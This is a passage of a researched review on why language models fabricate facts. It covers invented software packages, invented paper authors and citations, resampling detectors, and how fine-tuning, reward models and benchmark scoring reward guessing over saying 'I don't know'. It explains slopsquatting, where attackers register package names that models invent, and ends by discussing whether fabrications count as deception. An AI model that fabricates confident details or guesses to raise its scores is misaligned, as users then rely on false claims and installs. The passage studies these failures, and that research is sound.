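PRISM also casts doubt on earlier research into how models store facts. Much of that research used 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and treated them all as known. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these completions, or 42 percent, may rest on heuristics: 335 on prompt bias, 155 on name cues and 20 on both. About 365 of the 1,209 facts concerned subjects too little known for the model to have memorised the fact, and the filters for heuristics had flagged only about half of those.

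The figure of 510 is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. The filters can't tell whether the model used an available cue, so GPT-2 XL may really have learned some of the flagged facts. They also miss some cues, as the namesakes show.

### What happens inside the model

Recall and guessing also look different inside the network. Saynova and colleagues studied this with causal tracing. They ran the model on a sentence and saved its internal states. They then scrambled the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the original prediction, and restored the saved states one place at a time. If restoring a state brings the probability back, that state matters for the prediction.

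The most important states for exact recall were in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name, which fits the account that those layers retrieve facts about a person. The late layers at the end of the sentence mattered most for guesswork and generic text. No single position was decisive for predictions from heuristics.

A second experiment blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence. This reduced the probability of the prediction by 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesswork and 7 percent for generic text. It made almost no difference for heuristics, which is surprising for answers that follow from a name. But the heuristics sample mixes answers based on name cues with answers based on prompt bias, so the average may hide the effect of the name.

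A small classifier trained on the causal tracing results assigned predictions to the right scenario 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. This is promising for detecting guesses, but the classifier may partly be detecting how familiar the name is, because all the heuristics examples have invented subjects and all the exact recall examples have fairly popular ones.

Mixing the scenarios can also mislead. When the researchers combined exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, even though two thirds of the sample came from heuristics and guesswork.

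### Invented software packages

Software packages are a convenient test case because public registries list every real one, so a program can check whether a name exists. Models writing code often recommend packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an evaluation of 16 models in which 19.7 percent of the recommended packages were invented. The invented packages had 205,474 distinct names.

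The rate of invented packages varies greatly with the model and the programming language. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63 percent of the packages it recommended for Rust. The rate also depends on what counts as invented. Modules that come with a language don't appear in its package registry, and counting them as invented raised one estimate from 24.7 to 32.3 percent.

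Every package has its own name, so there is no most common name for a model to default to. The huge number of distinct names therefore does not contradict the prediction of uniformity. If invented names are typical, they must be typical in form: the words they use, their length and their punctuation.

One way to measure form is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) compared the names of invented Rust packages, known as crates, with the closest real names. About 41 percent were one or two changes away, another 46 percent were three to five, and only 2.4 percent were ten or more. In earlier research on Python and JavaScript, nearly half of the invented names were at least six changes from a real one.

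When the distance is small, the model may be recalling a real crate imperfectly, or it may be making up a name that happens to be close to an existing one. Short names in a crowded registry are all close to one another, so it is hard to tell whether 86 percent within five changes is a lot without a baseline, such as the distance between each real crate's name and its nearest neighbour.

The punctuation of the invented names suggests imperfect recall rather than a guess at a typical name. In about a third of the cases, the invented name had the right words but lacked the hyphens of the corresponding real one, and models often ran the words together with capitals instead. Rust's convention is to separate words with hyphens, so a model that followed the base rates for Rust crates would get this right. The models may be following conventions from other languages or from code in general.

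Many invented names also resemble words in the request. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) compared the meaning of each invented name with the meaning of each word in the prompt. Across four models, between 52 and 57 percent of the names closely matched a prompt word. For example, someone who asks for help with parsing invoices might get a package with "invoice" in its name. Like BERT's "parliament", this guess comes from the question. It is a sensible guess because real packages are often named after their purpose.

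Attackers can exploit invented names that models repeat. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package under a name that models tend to invent and waits for programmers to install it. The attack works only if models give the same name to different people. *PackMonitor* points out that attackers can run popular models at scale and register the names that come up most often. A count of distinct invented names doesn't show how many of them recur.

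### Asking the same question again

If a model samples from broad base rates, its answer should change when someone repeats the question. Farquhar and colleagues built a detection method on this idea, semantic entropy. It samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model gives five answers about a composer's birthplace: "Paris", "in Paris", "Paris, France", "Lyon" and "Dijon". The first three form one group, so the shares are 60, 20 and 20 percent and the entropy is about 1.4 bits. The entropy would be zero if all five agreed and about 2.3 bits if all five differed. High entropy suggests that the model is making up its answer.

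Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, adds a second measurement, the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Crossing the two gives four categories:

| | Answers vary | Answers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low probability | Confabulation | Knotted |

Chauhan expected most answers about rare entities to be classed as confabulation and most answers about popular ones as entrenched. The test used five answers to each of 500 questions from PopQA, at a temperature of 1. Rare entities had at most 100 page views a month and popular ones at least 10,000. The next table adds up the categories to show how often answers varied or repeated.

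| Model | Rare entities: varied | Rare entities: repeated | Popular entities: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 41% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 42% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 50% | 69% |

The pattern has the expected direction, but the evidence about popular entities is weak. There were only 45 of them, and they differed clearly from moderately popular ones only for Llama. Although Chauhan presents the categories as types of error, the three popularity groups add up to 499 of the 500 questions, so the percentages seem to include correct answers. A model that has learned a fact will repeat it, so correct answers could explain most of the last column. The table therefore doesn't show that errors about popular entities mostly repeat.

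The 115 rare entities are more informative, because models probably got most of those questions wrong. Between 41 and 50 percent of the answers about them repeated, which is a lot if the models were guessing. Chauhan suggests that a model sometimes settles on the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" for an unknown person's occupation, and gives it every time.

Base rates alone would make a model's answers more stable for a strongly skewed attribute than for a flat one, even when the model has no information about the individual. In the made-up kind, 90 percent of people are politicians and 30 percent were born in Paris. A model that samples from those base rates will answer "politician" five times out of five for 59 percent of the people missing from its training data, but will answer "Paris" five times out of five for only 0.2 percent of them.

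This limits what resampling can detect. Among people the model has never read about, it is as likely to give five identical answers about a lawyer as about a politician, because its answers don't depend on the person. Agreement among the answers therefore can't distinguish wrong guesses from lucky ones. It can only help distinguish people the model has learned about from people it hasn't, and it does that poorly when the attribute is skewed.

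Flat attributes can produce repeated errors too, if a model is as overconfident about unseen people as the network that Zucchet and colleagues trained.

Resampling works moderately well on questions about real entities. Chauhan measures detectors by how often they rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. On PopQA, the best measure of agreement scored 67 percent for Llama, 77 percent for GPT-4o and 79 percent for Gemini. On questions that have no answer, the figures fell to 59, 50 and 50 percent. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the chosen measure required identical wording and gave all of these questions the same score, so it couldn't have told them apart.

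If a model repeatedly calls an obscure person a politician, a user could also ask the same question about several invented people with similar names. If the model calls them all politicians too, the repeated answer is no evidence that it has learned anything about the real person, although the answer may still be right.

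## What do invented authors and references show?

Researchers can use scholarly references to test both claims on the same answers. Databases record who wrote millions of papers, so a researcher can check every name that a model gives. Citation counts range from zero to many thousands. They are a closer measure of fact frequency than page views, because each citation normally repeats the paper's title and at least its first author.

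A guess at a paper's team of authors is hardly ever right by luck, unlike a guess at a birthplace, so nearly all of the model's guesses about authors show up as errors.

### Wrong names and citation counts

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all without web search, the title and year of a paper and asked who wrote it. The papers came from a collection of 1.92 million English-language articles published up to 2019. Half of these have seven citations or fewer, so a simple random sample would have contained almost no famous papers. The researchers instead drew up to 100 papers from each of 13 citation-count ranges in each of eight fields, from medicine to mathematics, for a total of 9,108.

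Their main error rate is the number of invented and missing authors divided by the number of different names across the true list and the model's list. If a paper has four authors and the model gives four names, only one of them right, the two lists contain seven different names. Three are missing authors and three are invented, so the error rate is six out of seven, or 86 percent.

For papers with 0–2 citations, all three models had error rates above 98 percent. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, the rate was 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude. In every field, each model tended to make fewer errors on papers with more citations. With field, year, title length and number of authors held constant, each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by 34 to 36 percent. For example, one doubling would lower an error rate of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1,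 to about 85 percent.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether highly cited papers appear more often in text. For 6,048 papers from the collection, they counted Google results for each title with its authors. They also used Infini-gram to count matches for the title and first author in the 6.1-trillion-token corpus of the open model OLMo 2. The table shows five of the 13 bins. The Google figures leave out the highest fifth of results in each bin, because short titles match unrelated pages. The last column shows what share of the names the three models gave were wrong.

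| Citations | Google results (mean) | Corpus matches (mean) | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 3.2 | 0.02 | 98.1% |
| 33–64 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 93.2% |
| 257–512 | 10.3 | 33.2 | 79.5% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 46.5 | 148.5 | 58.0% |
| 4,097 or more | 282.3 | 661.2 | 23.9% |

On average, citation counts are a reasonable proxy for how often a paper's title appears in the corpus. They are a poor guide to individual papers, since the median number of matches was zero in every bin except the highest. This is partly because exact search is sensitive to how the title is written. Capitalising every word cut the highest mean from 661 matches to 18.

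The proxy may also work less well in some fields. The correlation was strongest in computer science (−0.48 to −0.55) and weakest in materials science (−0.23 to −0.32). Zhong and colleagues suggest that paywalls and PDF-only publishing keep much of materials science out of training text. If so, a citation in materials science would correspond to less training text than one in computer science.

Most of the improvement occurs among a small minority of papers. About 89 percent of the full collection has 64 citations or fewer, and at least 93 percent of the names were wrong in every bin up to that point. The first claim holds here, but for the great majority of papers, being slightly less obscure hardly reduces the errors.

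These figures come from a prompt that asked only for names and gave the models no option to decline. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may overstate how often a deployed assistant would volunteer invented authors. GPT-4 often refused to give citations for district court cases, which supports this possibility.

### Typical names and typical lists

Zhong and colleagues used a program to sort surnames into 12 groups, such as Chinese, German and Korean. They then compared the invented names with those in the full collection using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. It was between 0.031 and 0.035 for the three models, a very close match. For instance, Chinese names made up 16.2 percent of the names in the full collection and 17.3 percent of the invented ones.

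This supports the second claim, but only coarsely. A model would produce the same match whether it drew names from the whole literature for every paper or guessed a likely country from each title. The 12 groups are also too broad to show whether a model overuses a few common surnames within a group.

The match was less close when the researchers counted each different surname only once. English or Western surnames were then over-represented by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 and Korean ones by 1.4 to 1.8, while Russian and French surnames were under-represented. Zhong and colleagues conclude that, for some groups, the models use a smaller range of names than appears in the literature.

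However, this comparison uses about 9,000 answers per model but 1.92 million papers. A small sample contains most of the common surnames and few of the rare ones, so a group with few surnames will look over-represented even if the model copies the literature exactly. That could explain the Korean figure, but it is less likely to explain the result for English names, which are very varied. Counting the different surnames in 9,000 real author lists would give a fairer baseline.

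The length of the lists is better evidence of a pull towards typical values. The models gave too many names for papers with few authors and too few for papers with the most. On average, they gave 2.5 names for single-author papers, of which 2.3 were wrong, 4.5 for papers with four or five authors, and 10 for papers with eleven or more. The models also adjusted to the field. For single-author papers, they gave 3.1 names in medicine, where papers in the sample average about five authors, and 2.1 in mathematics, where the average is 2.2.

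The prompt may have contributed to this. It contained six worked examples. The four on medical or biological subjects listed between 3 and 12 authors, while the other two, on the Canadian wine industry and on university teaching, listed one each. A model could have learned from these that medical papers have long author lists. One example had an all-Korean team, which might have encouraged Korean names. Repeating the test with different worked examples would show how much the examples mattered.

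Errors also became more common further down the author list. In answers with at least one correct author, GPT-4o missed the first author 42 percent of the time and the tenth 71 percent. It did no better on last authors, who are often the senior researchers. Many reference lists shorten long author lists to the first few names and "et al.", so later names probably appear less often in the training text. The rise in errors would then be an effect of fact frequency within a single paper, although the study doesn't test this.

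### Recognising a team the model can't name

A model that names almost none of a paper's authors may still have stored their names. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick the correct author list from four options for each of the same 9,108 papers. The three wrong lists had the right number of names, drawn at random from authors in the same field. To correct for guessing, they rescaled the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 100 percent.

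For papers with 0–2 citations, GPT-4o chose the right author list 84 percent of the time. When it had to supply the names itself, it got about 1 percent of them right. Among papers for which it gave wrong names more than half the time, it still recognised 94 percent of the teams. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the fabrications mainly reflect a failure to retrieve stored facts.

But the correct list may stand out for other reasons. Real co-authors often share a country or a speciality, which random names from the same field usually don't. GPT-4o might also have learned that one of the co-authors works on the subject in the title, even if it stored nothing about the paper itself.

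The researchers therefore repeated the test with harder wrong answers. In one version, they made each wrong list by replacing one author on the true list with someone from the same field. In the other, the replacement was a collaborator of the first author. The table shows the rescaled scores next to GPT-4o's accuracy on the open question.

| Citations | Open question | Random teams | One random replacement | One collaborator |
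|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 33–64 | 3.8% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| 257–512 | 13.2% | 98.5% | 95.2% | 82.3% |
| 4,097 or more | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

The version with one random replacement barely lowered the score for the least-cited papers, but it may have introduced a new cue. Suppose the true authors are A, B and C, and the wrong lists are X, B, C; A, Y, C; and A, B, Z. Only the true list is made up entirely of names that appear in other options, so a test-taker could pick it out without having heard of the paper. This works unless every wrong list replaces the same author, and Zhong and colleagues don't say whether that was the case. The collaborator version could have the same weakness. Single-author papers don't, so separate results for them would be informative.

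Using collaborators lowered the score for the least-cited papers to 53 percent, which corresponds to answering about 65 percent of the questions correctly when chance is 25 percent. So cues account for a substantial part of the original result. The rest could come from stored knowledge of the paper, or from knowledge of which collaborator works on the subject in the title.

The researchers compare their results to a psychological theory in which recalling something takes two steps, finding a candidate in memory and recognising it as correct. The theory predicts a small gap between recall and recognition when a memory is too weak for either. Yet for the least-cited papers the gap was still 52 points with collaborators and 78 with random teams. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o had stored the authors of most of these papers, since their titles and first authors appeared together only 0.02 times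 per paper in the OLMo 2 corpus. (Exact search misses many mentions, and GPT-4o's training text is different.)

Hiding the title would be a useful control, because GPT-4o would then have only the lists to use in choosing the right team. Another would be to test it on papers published after its training ended. It couldn't have stored those papers' author lists, though it might have information about the individual authors.

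Calderon and colleagues make a stronger case for retrieval failure on Wikipedia facts, because they tested whether a model could supply the fact itself. For obscure papers, GPT-4o often seems to have some relevant information that it can't turn into names, but it is unclear how often that information includes the actual author list.

### Signs of familiarity inside the network

Zhong and colleagues also looked for information about citation counts inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They used a probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a network's internal state, and applied it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any names.

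The probe explained 62 percent of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts for Qwen and 59 percent for Mistral. Famous papers may have recognisable subjects, so the researchers also tested the wording of the titles, which explained only 13 percent. After they removed that part, the probe still explained about half of the variation. The models therefore seem to represent how familiar a particular paper is, as well as how popular its subject is. Papers that the probe rated as more familiar had modestly lower error rates. For Qwen, the rate fell from 99 percent in the lowest tenth to 84 percent in the highest.

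These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened in the network. They took the average difference between the internal states for correctly and incorrectly attributed papers, and pushed the network away from the "correct" side while it answered 50 questions it normally got right. Qwen's error rate rose from 10 to 70 percent and Mistral's from 36 to 82 percent. Pushing in random directions also raised the error rates, to 30–48 percent for Qwen and 48–52 percent for Mistral. General disruption could therefore explain much of the effect for Qwen, but not all of it. Pushing toward the "correct" side didn't help the models recall authors they had got wrong. This suggests that the familiarity signal influences the answer but can't supply a missing name.

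### References that the model chooses

People ask a model to suggest papers more often than they ask who wrote a given one. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 19 were entirely invented. For the other 81, the similarity between the model's record and the real one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75), and records of papers with more than about 1,000 citations were nearly verbatim.

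In the authorship test, by contrast, 58 percent of the names were still wrong for papers with 1,025 to 2,048 citations. GPT-4.1 could choose which papers to suggest, so it probably favoured those it had learned well. The median citation count in Niimi's study was 818, compared with 7 in the collection that Zhong and colleagues sampled. The similarity score can also be high despite errors. One record with the right title and first author but the wrong co-authors still scored 0.80 out of 1.

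This kind of study can't easily measure how obscurity affects complete inventions, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count, so Niimi left the 19 invented papers out of the correlation. Zhong and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting the papers in advance, but that method gives less evidence about what happens when a model picks its own references.

The prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, so the model could at least have left out the authors or page numbers, even though the paper says that the output format effectively ruled out "I don't know".

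The invented references combine familiar parts into something believable and typical of the subject. In one of Niimi's examples, about a method of customer analysis, GPT-4.1 invented a paper on "RFM and CLV" in a real marketing journal and listed authors with the surnames of real marketing researchers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), several models produced references on 50 computer science topics, and author names were the least accurate field for every model. The base-rate argument would lead us to expect this, because a research area has only a few major venues and plausible years but a very large number of possible teams of authors.

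Obscure topics might also lead to more inventions than familiar ones. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health topics that differed in public familiarity and scientific maturity. Comparing topics can't easily separate the effect of an obscure topic from the effect of obscure papers, because less familiar topics have fewer well-known papers to cite. Niimi found lower accuracy for some recent techniques than for image-processing topics and attributed it to less training text, but the differences are uncertain because each topic had only five references.

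A model's own answers can help expose an invented reference. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) asked models who wrote the references they had produced. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and accurate ones for real references. Author lists suit this check much better than occupations do, because there is no usual author list for a model to repeat.

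But an inconsistent answer doesn't prove that a paper is invented. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested got nearly all authors wrong for real but little-cited papers, so a real paper with two citations would probably fail the same check.

### False references in published papers

Invented references now appear in the scientific literature in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. Some references fail to match any database because of ordinary mistakes, so the researchers used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. If the trend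 continued to the end of the year, these repositories gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The names in invented references lean towards prominent researchers. Listed authors who matched real people had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references. We would expect this from a model that favours the most likely names too strongly. But the real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent researchers, so the preference isn't specific to invented ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, describes a reference with a real title and venue whose listed authors were all prominent in the field but had nothing to do with the paper.

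Invented references also listed fewer authors than real ones did. This might happen if models favour the most common team size rather than the average, which a few very large teams raise. In the collection that Zhong and colleagues used, for example, papers average 3.2 authors but the most common number is one.

A second large audit, led by Maxim Topaz and published in *The Lancet*, found far fewer cases but an equally steep rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

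The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.015 percent of references, nearly twenty times lower than the PubMed Central estimate by Zhao and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to how references were selected. As Practical Neurology notes, the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, and many invented references presumably have none. The audit also couldn't determine what caused the fabrications, and the causes may include paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

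Both audits looked for titles that don't exist, so they missed real papers with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that such cases are relatively few. But *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, in which only 66 of 100 faulty references were total fabrications.

Invented references are far less common in published work than in direct tests of models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of invented references ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5 mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini also gave fewer references than most of the other models for the same prompts, so it may have been more selective. In neurocritical care, a specialised medical field, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports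 that 27 percent of GPT's references and 50 percent of Grok's were fabricated.

### References from assistants that search

The evidence so far is mixed on whether online search reduces invented references, although it should help because an assistant that looks up a paper doesn't have to recall its authors. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, whose rates of invalid references ranged from 14 to 95 percent, and found that search had no consistent effect. It attributes the errors to limits in what the models know about the literature. But a successful lookup would make up for those limits, so the models may not have searched for each reference, or may not have used what they found.

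Zhong and colleagues didn't test search, but they cite research by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) in which search-based assistants still made reference errors at non-trivial rates. Even a correct lookup can return the wrong author list, because different versions of a paper sometimes have different authors.

Invented references in published papers kept increasing through 2025, while assistants with search were becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these assistants may have contributed to the steep rise from mid-2024 by making it easier to generate citations automatically. The number in print also depends on how many researchers use the assistants and how carefully they check the results, so the rise doesn't mean that assistants with search invent more per reference than models without it.

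## Why does the model supply a detail instead of declining?

Rare mention can explain why a model lacks a fact, and base rates can explain which value it guesses. Training helps explain why it guesses instead of answering "I don't know". Pretraining does little to teach a model to decline, because biographers rarely write that a birthplace is unknown. Whether a finished assistant declines therefore depends largely on its post-training.

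### What fine-tuning teaches about unfamiliar questions

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example questions with good answers. The model will have learned about some of their subjects in pretraining but not others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the unfamiliar examples determine how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions.

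When an example is familiar, the model can lower its loss by connecting the question to something it has already stored. When an example is unfamiliar, it has nothing to connect, but it can still learn what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", the one distribution over responses that gives the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar examples:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)

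Here s_i is the target answer or reward for unfamiliar example i, and L is the loss. P_unf is the same for every question, and Kang and colleagues predicted that a model's output would move towards it as questions became less familiar. The image classifiers that Kang tested in 2023 fell back on an average over all their training labels, whereas in this theory a pretrained model falls back on an average over only the unfamiliar examples.

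They tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They measured how familiar each question was by asking it to the model before fine-tuning. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used the probability the model assigned to the correct letter. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones.

The MMLU experiment compared two fine-tuned models. In the first model's training data, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's data was the same except that the right answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25 percent for each letter, while the second model's approached 50 percent B and 50 percent C. The training data differed only in the unfamiliar examples, so those examples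 must have caused the difference in predictions.

The TriviaQA experiment compared three sets of labels:

| Fine-tuning labels | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" labels, but not matched to familiarity | No change with familiarity |

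The third set is the control. It shows that a model learns when to decline only if the examples of declining coincide with questions it can't answer, no matter how many examples it sees.

Accurate fine-tuning data can teach a model to fabricate. Suppose an expert writes a correct biography of a composer whom the model has never read about. The model has no stored facts to connect with the birthplace in the biography, so the main thing it can learn is to name a city when asked where an unfamiliar composer was born. Kalai and colleagues cite a related finding that fine-tuning on new information at first reduced fabrication and later increased it.

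This is a better explanation of whether the model answers than of which answer it gives. When the only possible answers were four letters, the fine-tuning examples could set the whole distribution of guesses. But a fine-tuning set would contain few composers' birthplaces, so the tendency to name Paris presumably still comes from pretraining. Kang and colleagues also point out that their theory describes wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

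### When guessing earns more than abstaining

Reinforcement learning works similarly, except that the model's blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes on both sets of questions. The fourth column of this table is the average reward for picking one of four letters at random.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Random guess | Better choice |
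|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | Guess |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | Abstain |

As predicted, models trained with the first scheme guessed more often as questions became less familiar, while models trained with the second abstained more often.

With the second scheme, an answer is worth giving only if its probability of being right, p, is above 0.6, because only then is the expected score, 2p − 3(1 − p), positive. A model that knew only the base rates should therefore not guess that an obscure composer was born in Paris if 30 percent of composers were born there. But it should still guess that an obscure person is a politician if 90 percent of people of that kind are politicians, so even a well-designed penalty doesn't eliminate every guess based on what is typical.

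For longer texts such as biographies, checking every claim during training is slow and expensive. Developers often use a reward model instead, which is a model that predicts how good a response is. It has gaps in its knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on data in which every unfamiliar example was true, and it increasingly rated unfamiliar statements as true. Another, whose unfamiliar examples were all false, did the opposite. A reward model of the first type would encourage an assistant to fabricate, because it would give high scores to invented details it couldn't check.

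To test how much a reward model's errors on unfamiliar facts matter, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, then trained it further with one of two reward models. The standard reward model had learned from graded GPT-3.5 responses and greatly overestimated the quality of responses containing unfamiliar facts. The "conservative" one had learned from graded responses by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama gets most unfamiliar facts wrong, so its responses containing them mostly had low grades.

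| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version made far fewer false claims than the model that was only fine-tuned, and at least as many true ones. When asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model that was only fine-tuned described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The conservative version's answer, that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, was still partly wrong but much less specific.

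### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this makes fabrication persist after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any nonzero chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A model that guesses birthdays at random would gain about 0.27 points per 100 questions, and one that answers "Paris" for every composer in the made-up example would gain 30.

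This kind of grading rewards typical details as well as guessing, because the most common value is the guess most likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications.

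OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much accuracy scores can hide:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong when it answered | 54% | 76% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. But frequent abstention doesn't mean that the remaining answers are reliable, since GPT-5-thinking-mini still got more than half of them wrong.

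Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 percent, an error costs 1 point, and guessing Paris loses 0.4 points on average. With a threshold of 75 percent, an error should cost 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because they expect a few separate tests of fabrication to have little influence beside hundreds of accuracy tests.

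The paper proves that guessing maximises a benchmark score, but it contains no experiment showing that a change in scoring changes how a model behaves. OpenAI writes in its blog post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but give developers the wrong incentives. The reward experiments by Kang and colleagues support part of the argument by showing that a model learns to guess when abstaining is penalised as much as an error. They don't show that commercial developers train with such rewards.

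*Paper close reading*, a blog post about the paper's abstract and introduction, raises further objections. If pressure to do well on benchmarks keeps fabrication going, it is odd that the leading commercial models fabricate less while their benchmark scores keep rising. Developers might also be able to train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. The post suggests another cause is that the people and reward models that grade answers in post-training can't always spot a plausible falsehood. The overgenerous reward model in the biography experiment is one example.

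The post also describes repeating the question about Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to give a date, but the default DeepSeek model gave three wrong ones. The prompt had asked for an answer only "if you know". After a small change in wording that explicitly offered the option of saying it didn't know, DeepSeek declined too. One question can't establish how often any of these models fabricate, but the result suggests that DeepSeek had some usable signal that it didn't know the answer, which the first prompt didn't bring out.

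### Are fabrications guesses or lies?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares a model to a student taking a test. A student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin might write "Thomas Edison", because Edison is the answer to many questions about inventors. Most students wouldn't invent a whole essay with made-up sources, since the small chance of being right isn't worth the embarrassment. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and it has spent its entire training guessing. Alexander therefore asks why models ever stop fabricating, and answers that companies reduce fabrication in post-training.

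This fits the grading argument and the base-rate account well. But the training loss does penalise misplaced confidence, so Alexander goes too far in writing that pretraining doesn't punish wrong guesses. Pretraining does, however, lack a way to leave the answer blank. Models also don't always estimate accurately how likely their guesses are to be right, though the student comparison implies that they do. The small network that Zucchet and colleagues trained was overconfident about people who weren't in its training data.

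Alexander cites evidence that researchers see activity in features related to deception when models hallucinate. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that tends to accompany a particular idea or type of text. He wanted to call fabrications "lies", but friends talked him out of it because the model has no better answer to hide.

His post doesn't describe the experiment behind this claim. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a relevant lie detector under the heading "Lie and hallucination detection". It scores each token by how weakly the network's internal activity matches a pattern associated with honesty. In one test, the detector flagged phrases in which the model discussed what would happen if it lied. The paper notes that this complicates lie detection. Since the detector can respond to discussion of lying, it can't show that a fabricated birthplace is a lie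 without further tests. It might instead be responding to low confidence or to invented content in general, as in fiction.

Other research distinguishes hallucination from deception. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for conflating hallucination with intentional deception. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) separates whether a model has the relevant knowledge from whether its answer expresses it. It argues that deception and hallucination can look alike in the output but have different internal causes. Its experiments used questions about entities and changed the model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge intact.

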